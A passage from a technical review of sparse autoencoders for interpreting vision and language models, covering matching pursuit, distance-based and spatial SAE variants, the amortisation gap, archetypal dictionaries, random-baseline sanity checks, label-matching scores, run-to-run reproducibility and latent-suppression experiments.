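But matching pursuit is greedy, so an early mistake can spoil the code. Suppose x is the sum of two perpendicular atoms, d₁ and d₂, each at strength 1. The dictionary also contains an atom made of equal parts of d₁, d₂ and a third direction perpendicular to both. This atom has an inner product of 1.15 with x, compared with 1 for d₁ and d₂, so matching pursuit chooses it first. After two steps the squared error is still 0.56, although d₁ and d₂ would have reproduced x exactly.

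Costa and colleagues tested SAEs on a known hierarchy of 20 concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the overlap between siblings but mixed children with their parents, as in feature absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but wrongly made siblings point away from one another. Only the matching pursuit SAE both preserved the overlap between siblings and kept children separate from their parents, and only when that overlap was low to moderate. At high overlap, it did both less well.

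Matching pursuit also gave a higher R² at comparable L0 on SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT. The atoms in its dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in other SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms it chose for the same input overlapped less, so coherence (the overlap across the whole dictionary) is not enough to judge a dictionary by.

On CLIP, the matching pursuit SAE learned many latents that responded to both pictures and captions, whereas ordinary SAEs learned few, as in Papadimitriou and colleagues' study. Costa and colleagues suspect that once the algorithm has subtracted what is specific to pictures or text, the residual contains what they share. The separation between pictures and captions in earlier results may therefore be due as much to the encoder as to CLIP.

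Unlike k in a TopK SAE, the number of steps can safely change after training, because an extra step never increases the error. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links this to a property established in the original work on matching pursuit, that each new residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. This flexibility requires more computing time, because a simple implementation compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their SAE is better in general, and they warn that it may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy.

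### Concepts that a flat boundary can't separate

A latent in an L1 SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts lie at positions 0, 2 and 6 along a line. A latent with a threshold of 4 can respond only to the concept at 6. No latent can respond only to the concept at 2, because any threshold low enough to include it also includes the one at 6.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines what each type of SAE assumes about the shape of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs allow more flexible regions because their latents compete, but they assume that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents.

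They tested the assumption about boundaries on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on every point of a concept and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an easily separable cluster, but never more than 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin, which no flat boundary could separate.

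In another test, Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters that filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and explained over 80% of the variance for nearly all of them. This counts in favour of the L1 penalty, which allows the number of latents to vary with the input.

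The remedy Hindupur and colleagues propose, SpaDE, measures distances instead of taking weighted sums. Each latent has a prototype Wᵢ, a point in activation space, and the code is

z = sparsemax(−λd), where dᵢ = ‖x − Wᵢ‖²

Here λ is a scale factor, not the weight of an L1 penalty. Sparsemax finds the set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and are closest to its inputs, and it usually sets many of them to exactly zero. If three prototypes are at squared distances of 1, 1.4 and 4, then λ = 1 gives latents of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With λ = 5 only the nearest prototype is active, and with λ = 0.1 all three are. The scale of the activations matters again, because if the activations and prototypes grow by a factor of c, the squared distances grow by a factor of c², and λ has to shrink by the same factor to keep the code unchanged.

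SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster. On DINOv2 activations from ten ImageNet classes, it had the most selective latents of the four SAEs and scored 1 for the tench, the English springer, the French horn and the gas pump. But each SAE had only 200 latents, fewer than the number of entries in an activation vector, so the experiment didn't test a large dictionary. The classes were also mutually exclusive, which suits a method based on distance, whereas a street photograph can contain several concepts at once, such as a dog, a car and rain. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the risk that SpaDE's latents become too specialised.

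### Concepts that cover several patches

All the methods so far encode each patch of an image separately. The L1 loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patch vectors of every image would not change it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this is why a latent for grass may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents activate instead. The loss does not favor one latent that covers a region over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

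Nearby patches are not independent in DINOv2. A patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation vector than the same number of random patches from the same image, and nearby patches were more similar than distant ones at every depth. Mencattini and colleagues therefore split each patch's code into a smooth part s, which should match that of its neighbours, and a local part r for edges and small objects. For just two neighbouring patches and one concept, their Spatial-SAE adds this to the loss:

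(μ/2)[(s₁ − s₂)² + (r₁ + r₂)²]

A concept present at strength 1 on both patches adds nothing to the penalty if the smooth part represents it, but adds 2μ if the local part does. A concept present on only one patch adds μ/2 either way, so a hole in the lawn is now penalized.

Spatial-SAE recovered known concepts better than the ordinary version in 288 of 300 synthetic tests. The synthetic data had the same division into smooth and local parts that the method assumes, so the method was likely to do well. On real DINOv2 activations, its latents also followed regions and concepts more closely. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine spatial detail, which may be acceptable for finding grass and ceilings but not for studying thin edges.

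### The limit of a one-step encoder

Even an SAE with the correct atoms and no penalty can return the wrong code, because its encoder is too simple. One example has three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, so d₃ = −(d₁ + d₂). Every vector in the plane has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active atoms, so a correct code always exists.

Latent 1 computes ReLU(w·x + b). To return the right strength whenever concept 1 occurs with concept 2, it needs w·d₁ = 1, w·d₂ = 0 and b = 0, which makes w·d₃ = −1. When concept 1 occurs at strength 2 with concept 3 at strength 1, the latent then returns 1 instead of 2, so no choice of w and b works for both combinations.

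*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves more generally that an encoder with one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't recover all N concepts when they are compressed into fewer than N dimensions and up to K of them are active, with K at least 2. This holds even if there are enough dimensions for compressed sensing to recover the concepts. The difference between the encoder's code and the best one is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one learned mapping to all inputs instead of optimising the code for each input.

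The theorem shows that the gap isn't zero, but not how large it is. In the 2022 toy data, the gap seems to have been small enough for the SAE to find the right directions. On that data, an encoder that used each atom as the weights for its own feature would have picked up interference of roughly 0.08, compared with an average active feature strength of 0.5.

The paper measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. It scored each method by the correlation between true and estimated concept strengths. When the encoders learned from the true strengths, one with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. When the methods were given the true dictionary, the larger encoder was again better, by nearly 10%, but optimising the strengths separately for each input did best. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary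 and the strengths, sparse coding, which also optimises each input separately during training, beat the others by over 10%. The gap was larger with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions.

On GPT-2, the latents from the encoder with a hidden layer were easier to interpret than those from the ordinary SAE, even though a stronger encoder could find codes that reconstruct well but mean little to people. Descriptions of its latents predicted activations with a median F1 score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. These scores don't show whether the network itself uses those features, which was Bricken and colleagues' concern about stronger encoders. The experiment also used only the strongest activations to write the descriptions.

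### Telling the penalty, the encoder and the dictionary apart

Replacing one part of a poor SAE at a time can show where its error comes from. The refitting test described earlier, which changes only the values of the active latents, mainly shows shrinkage. Letting a solver choose the latents too, at the same L0, shows the encoder's mistakes. Any remaining error comes from the atoms or from an L0 that is too low for the data, provided the solver finds a nearly optimal code. Matching pursuit can be the solver, but because it is greedy, it may make the atoms look worse than they are.

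In the three-atom example, suppose each latent's encoder weights equal its own atom. For x = 2d₁ + d₃, only latent 1 is active, with a value of 1.5, and the squared error is 0.75. Refitting that value doesn't reduce the error, but choosing the latents freely reduces it to zero. The whole error therefore comes from the encoder, so lowering λ or enlarging the dictionary would be the wrong response.

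A linear decoder can reproduce activations with almost no error even when its atoms don't each represent a separate concept. This happens when atoms finely tile a circle and when features are absorbed. Finding such cases requires looking at how latents behave together, or at inputs where a latent should be active but isn't.

### Several dictionaries for the same activations

The circle also shows why two training runs can learn different dictionaries. If all orientations are equally common, rotating the eight atoms by 10 degrees gives a different dictionary with exactly the same loss. The random starting point determines which dictionary training finds.

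Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, reduce this freedom by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the atoms inside the convex hull of the data. The constraint is meant to keep atoms out of regions that the network's activations never reach and to make different training runs produce similar atoms.

The constraint can't determine the correct atoms for the circle, because the circle's hull is a disc that contains every rotation of them. It can also rule out a correct atom. If the "dalmatian" direction f₂ always appears with the "dog" direction f₁, activations contain either f₁ alone or f₁ + f₂, and no weighted average of those is f₂ alone. An archetypal SAE that follows the constraint strictly therefore can't represent "dalmatian" separately from "dog". Its atoms may be more stable from run to run but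 still merge nested concepts.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an archetypal SAE on DINOv2 with 32,000 latents, about eight of them active per token. They grouped the ImageNet vectors into 128,000 clusters and built the atoms from the cluster centres, because using all the vectors would have been too computationally demanding. The SAE's R² was above 0.88.

Fel and colleagues then looked at which latents matter for different tasks. Latents for object boundaries dominated for dividing a picture into regions, and those for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture helped to estimate depth. For classification, many classes relied on what they call "Elsewhere" latents, which are active everywhere except on the object. These latents stop being active when the object is removed, so they do more than detect background. An analyst who assumed that a concept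 is located where its latent is active would misread them.

The dictionary's atoms overlapped more than random ones, some formed opposite pairs, and a few latents that encoded position were active almost everywhere. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that a purely sparse, near-orthogonal description is incomplete. However, part of the overlap could come from the archetypal constraint, because real activation vectors tend to resemble one another and so do their averages. Comparing the dictionary with that of an unconstrained SAE trained on the same activations would show how much of the overlap comes from the constraint.

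Under an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, each activation vector is a sum of a few parts, and each part is a weighted average of landmarks. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a point among animals, a point among colours and a point among textures. Attention could produce this structure, because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds these outputs together. A linear decoder can still reproduce such a sum, but a latent's value now measures closeness to a landmark, which has a maximum, instead of a strength that can grow without limit. Pushing a latent beyond that maximum would take the network outside its normal range, which may be why strong edits often stop working.

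The evidence is still preliminary. About ten landmarks per image matched or beat the SAE's reconstruction, but landmarks fitted to a single picture have an advantage over a dictionary shared across all of ImageNet. The proof covers only what attention adds to the vectors, not the transformer layer's feed-forward part or the input that the layer passes through. It also doesn't apply to convolutional classifiers such as InceptionV1, which have no attention heads.

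If the hypothesis is right, the final activations generally don't determine which parts were added to produce them. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, and also the sum of three line segments. Activations that fill a hexagon could therefore come from two concepts with three landmarks each, or from three concepts that each vary between two extremes. The shape alone can't distinguish these possibilities, though how often each point occurs might favour one. Fel and colleagues suggest using signals from inside the network, such as the separate outputs of the attention heads, which an SAE trained on a single layer doesn't receive.

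## Checks against people, labelled concepts and random baselines

An SAE can have a high R² and a low L0 even if none of its atoms represents a concept. Suppose it has 3,200 atoms in a 100-dimensional space and uses 20 of them for each input. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose those 20, so even if the atoms were random, some combination would come fairly close to almost any activation vector. Testing whether an atom points along "fur", or anything else a person could name, requires a comparison with something outside the SAE.

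### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built this case with artificial data by drawing 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and adding up about 20 of them to make each vector. Recovering these directions is much harder than in the 2022 test, where an L1 SAE recovered nearly all of them, because that test had only twice as many directions as dimensions. But every SAE had the advantage of the correct number of latents and the correct L0, which nobody knows for a real network.

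When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an R² of about 0.67. But only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom in the BatchTopK SAE. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, so recovering them was possible.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAEs, none with an L1 penalty, on a dataset whose features differ widely in frequency, as real features do. All four reached an R² of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. These percentages make the SAEs look worse than they are on a typical input, because the most common 8% of features in this dataset account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The SAEs mostly missed rare features, but those are often the ones an analyst is looking for.

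### Matching latents to labels

For real pictures, the closest substitute for a list of true features is a set of human labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses the 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, that annotators assigned to the CUB bird photographs, and the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO.

They recorded each latent as on or off for each picture and used F1 to compare it with each label. F1 is twice the number of pictures with both the label and the active latent, divided by the number with the label plus the number with the active latent. The simplest method matches each label to the latent with the highest F1.

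One label may need several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also built groups with a greedy method like matching pursuit. It picks the best latent, removes the labelled pictures it covers, and picks the next latent for the pictures that remain. It stops when F1 no longer improves, or after three latents in the main experiments. For example, suppose ten pictures have a label. Latent A is active only on six of them, for an F1 of 0.75. Latent B is active on the other four and on two unlabelled pictures, for an F1 of 0.5. Together they reach 0.91. The version that worked best gives false alarms more weight than missed pictures when it picks a latent. This makes sense because a later latent can cover a missed picture but can't undo a false alarm.

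Larger dictionaries also match more labels by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

The comparison covered TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on class-token vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. All except JumpReLU normally had 32 active latents. None was a plain L1 SAE, although the TopK and BatchTopK losses included an L1 penalty on the selected latents. The on-or-off rule could lower L1 SAEs' scores, because it counts the faintest activation as much as a strong one. For example, a latent active on half of all pictures can't score above 0.33 for a label that applies to a tenth of them.

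Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents for every type of SAE. For the Matryoshka SAE on COCO, the F1 of groups of up to ten latents was higher than the untrained baseline by 0.34 when the SAE had 256 latents and by 0.40 when it had 2,048. No SAE came close to a linear classifier trained on CLIP's vectors with the labels. CLIP's activations therefore contain information about the attributes that small groups of latents do not capture.

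In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents on CLIP, matching on the bird data was best with k = 16 or 32 active latents and fell sharply above that. On COCO, matching was stable up to k = 32 and then fell.

A latent for a concept that nobody labelled can't raise the score, however clean it is. With at most three latents per label, the 80 COCO labels can be matched to at most 240 latents, or 6% of a dictionary of 4,096. The score therefore measures how many of the labels have latents, and most of a large dictionary doesn't affect it. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents represent backgrounds or low-level patterns that the network needs.

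The examples also show that matches failed for different reasons. Latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange underparts. A latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. For purple underparts, a rare attribute, none of the four pictures with the strongest activations was correct. Some pictures of striped breasts counted as errors because the annotation was wrong.

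### Changing one attribute of a picture

A tennis latent can match the "sports ball" label because balls and tennis courts appear together. To separate the two, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. The generator changed one attribute in each of 2,933 bird pairs, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, and removed one kind of object in each of 2,534 COCO pairs. The researchers checked every COCO pair by eye, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck, they rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged bird pairs, so some faulty edits probably remain.

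The TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents respond to the edit. Suppose the "spotted" latents switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in 40%, with no changes in the wrong direction. The score would be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where objects are only removed.

The score was near zero for untrained SAEs and random activations and clearly higher for trained SAEs, but the average monosemanticity score changed little between the three. In the user study for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, people mostly agreed with the monosemanticity score when they compared pairs of image sets. However, a measure can rank individual latents sensibly and still be useless when averaged over the whole SAE.

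Better matching did not always mean a better response to edits. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across SAEs when matching used groups of latents, and negatively correlated when it used single latents. Larger dictionaries seem to contain more latents that merely occur together with a label.

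Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which here means small ones. On the birds, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for CLIP matched the labelled concepts best with 512 and 256 latents, fewer than the entries in CLIP's vector. SAEs were originally used to find more features than a layer has neurons, and SAEs this small can't do that. The training data may also explain part of the result. CUB has only about 6,000 training pictures, with one vector each, so an SAE with 4,096 latents has fewer than two distinct training vectors per latent. Reconstruction of the test birds got worse as the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries grew, a sign of overfitting. On COCO, which has many more pictures, TAPAScore still fell for most of the largest CLIP dictionaries, but only mildly for DINOv2.

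Latents matched to unedited attributes should have stayed the same, but the edits switched them on or off in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but one change in five cases matters to anyone who wants to read a single latent as a single attribute.

### SAEs with random parts

An untrained SAE is an easy opponent. For their experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used stronger ones, in which training could change some parts of the SAE but not others:

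- In the frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.

The activations came from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma. Probing measures how accurately one or five latents predict a concept, such as a text's sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving its other facts unchanged.

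| | R² | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. In their main results, the best baseline scored 0.69 against the trained SAE's 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, they chose the best baseline separately for each test, and no single baseline achieved both scores. Across layers, models and SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of R² and in 41 of 60 comparisons of single-latent probing and causal editing. Each setting had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two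 SAEs are equal.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature, so a soft-frozen atom can learn a lot. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with the feature. Under that limit, single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so the loose limit doesn't fully explain the soft-frozen decoder's scores.

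The SAE with a frozen decoder could still do well at probing because probing depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder, which decides this, was free to learn. The autointerpretability score also depends on when latents are active. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A trained network probably places related inputs close together, so even a random direction can pick out a group that a person could describe.

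Some of these tests are too noisy or insensitive to be conclusive. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on causal editing, and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests for language models, and found two of its measures unfit for use. The others varied more when rerun on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that autointerpretability scores also depend on the procedure used. Korznikov and colleagues' 0.90 is an accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the correlations that Chiaburu and colleagues reported for image models.

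For image models, Korznikov and colleagues offer only a visual comparison. They took Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for four layers of CLIP, made untrained copies, and looked at pictures that activated rare latents at different strengths. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The numerical gaps in the table therefore can't be applied to an image classifier, but the general warning still applies because the reasoning about R² holds for any activation vectors. Chiaburu and colleagues' L1 SAEs are a possible example, because their atoms may have stayed random. Few of the measures in that study correlated with one another.

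Klotz and colleagues' more favourable result is compatible with this. Their baseline SAE was completely untrained, whereas the frozen SAEs had trained encoders or decoders. Klotz and colleagues also used dictionaries of at most 4,096 latents. A dictionary of 73,728 latents is much more likely to contain a few that predict a given concept by chance, and Klotz and colleagues saw this effect on a small scale when their untrained SAE's matching scores rose with its size. Testing frozen baselines with the label matching and the edited pictures, and including an L1 SAE in the tests, would make the two sets of findings comparable.

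### Agreement between training runs

If atoms are features of the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points should find roughly the same ones. *PhysSAE* (2026) tests this by pairing the atoms of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their total cosine similarity. For networks that solve physics equations, the average similarity of the pairs was about 0.35.

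The cosine similarity between matched atoms in two dictionaries means little without a random baseline. For two independent random dictionaries, each with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, an atom's best match in the other has a cosine similarity of about 0.16. This baseline is higher in fewer dimensions.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tracked this similarity during training, using a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when the atoms of different runs were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline. Liu also found the same pattern in Pythia language models. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports similarities within 1.5% of the random baseline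 in short runs whose reconstruction appeared to have converged. Longer training made the atoms more alike, but agreement between the latents' activations lagged behind.

A result from Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma could explain this. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE had an R² of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, but most atoms still pointed near their random starting directions. Two runs with different starting points can't agree at that stage. A researcher who stops training when R² levels off may be inspecting atoms that depend more on the random seed than on the network.

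An SAE's main latents can be reproducible even when average agreement across runs is low. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' SAEs for SigLIP2, the few latents that accounted for nearly all the activation were similar across runs, although most of the dictionary was not. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar division in language models, where stable latents contained most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they covered much the same part of activation space in every run. For example, rotating two perpendicular atoms by 45 degrees within their plane leaves that plane unchanged, but each original atom then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its best match.

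Training choices also affect consistency between runs. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely measure this consistency and reports that suitable choices, such as TopK, can make it high. Archetypal SAEs restrict the atoms to increase it. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the atoms are right. Feature absorption lowers the L1 loss whatever the starting point, so ten runs could all learn the same "dog" latent that stays off for dalmatians.

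It is unknown how long an L1 SAE on an image classifier must train before its atoms become reproducible. Atoms are probably less likely to be reproducible when each image supplies only one vector, because there are then few distinct vectors for each latent.

### Changing a latent and observing the output

None of the label tests shows whether the network uses what a latent detects. Stevens and colleagues tested this by using the editing method described earlier to change latents in L1 SAEs. The SAEs had 24,576 latents and were trained on patch vectors from layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2.

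Besides the blue jay, the researchers give three other examples from a bird classifier built on CLIP, which was 79.9% accurate on CUB. They first named a latent from the pictures that activated it, then suppressed that latent.

| Bird | Suppressed latent | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Dark necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
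| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case, the newly predicted species resembles the original one without the suppressed trait. Inspection alone couldn't have shown that the "yellow feathers" direction affects the prediction. The latent already had its name before the test, and the change fits that name, so coincidence is less likely than if the researchers had looked for an explanation afterwards.

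They also trained a linear classifier to label each DINOv2 patch as sand, water, bed and so on. Suppressing a sand latent in every patch changed the beach's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the labels in the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. Suppressing a car latent removed the labels for the cars and a van in a street scene.

Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged patches as a sign that the atoms are nearly independent directions, but there may be a simpler explanation. If suppressing a latent means setting it to zero, this does not directly affect patches where it was already zero. Those patches can change only through the last transformer layer, where patches exchange information. The experiment shows that the sand latent is active in the right place, but it is a weak test of whether its atom overlaps with others.

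The bird examples have a related limit. If a linear classifier reads the edited vector directly, adding an amount Δz of atom d changes the score for class c by

Δz (w_c · d)

where w_c is the classifier's weight vector for that class. Any direction with a large enough product can change the prediction, whether or not it stands for a concept. A control would shift the vector by the same distance in random directions, or along other active atoms, and count how often the prediction changes to a similar bird. Joseph and colleagues' experiment on CelebA included a comparable control with random latents. Stevens and colleagues report no control of this kind and no success rate over many pictures. They also chose λ and the learning rate by looking at the latents, so their examples come from SAEs selected for looking interpretable.

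Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 by inspecting which pictures activated their SAE latents. One CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The nearest DINOv2 latent also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps. They conclude that training with captions taught CLIP concepts that DINOv2 lacks. That is plausible, but an SAE can miss a rare feature that the network represents, as the artificial data showed. A linear classifier trained to recognise Brazilian pictures from DINOv2's activations would test the conclusion without relying on the SAE.

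### Interpretable latents and features the network uses

The evidence that SAE latents are more interpretable than neurons is better than the evidence that they are the features the model uses. Latents did better than random vectors and the original coordinates in Olson and colleagues' WordNet test, and modestly better than neurons at most layers in Chiaburu and colleagues' comparison. These results show that an SAE can give a person a more convenient set of directions to look at.

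A direction that is easy to interpret may play no part in the network's decision. An aircraft classifier might represent the colour of the sky, and an SAE might find a clean latent for it, even if later layers don't use that information. The classifier may also rely on a combination of traits that has no simple name, and an analyst would then dismiss the corresponding latent as muddled.

Interventions can separate these cases if they have suitable controls. A stricter test would combine the method of Klotz and colleagues, who change the picture and observe the latent, with that of Stevens and colleagues, who change the latent and observe the output. A researcher could take a photograph and a copy edited to change only the breast pattern, record how the matched latents differ between them, and apply only that difference to the original photograph's activations. If the classifier's scores then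 move about as far as they do for the edited copy, and frozen or random atoms do much worse, the latents account for how the classifier uses the breast pattern. If the scores hardly move, the classifier is relying on something about the pattern that those latents don't capture.
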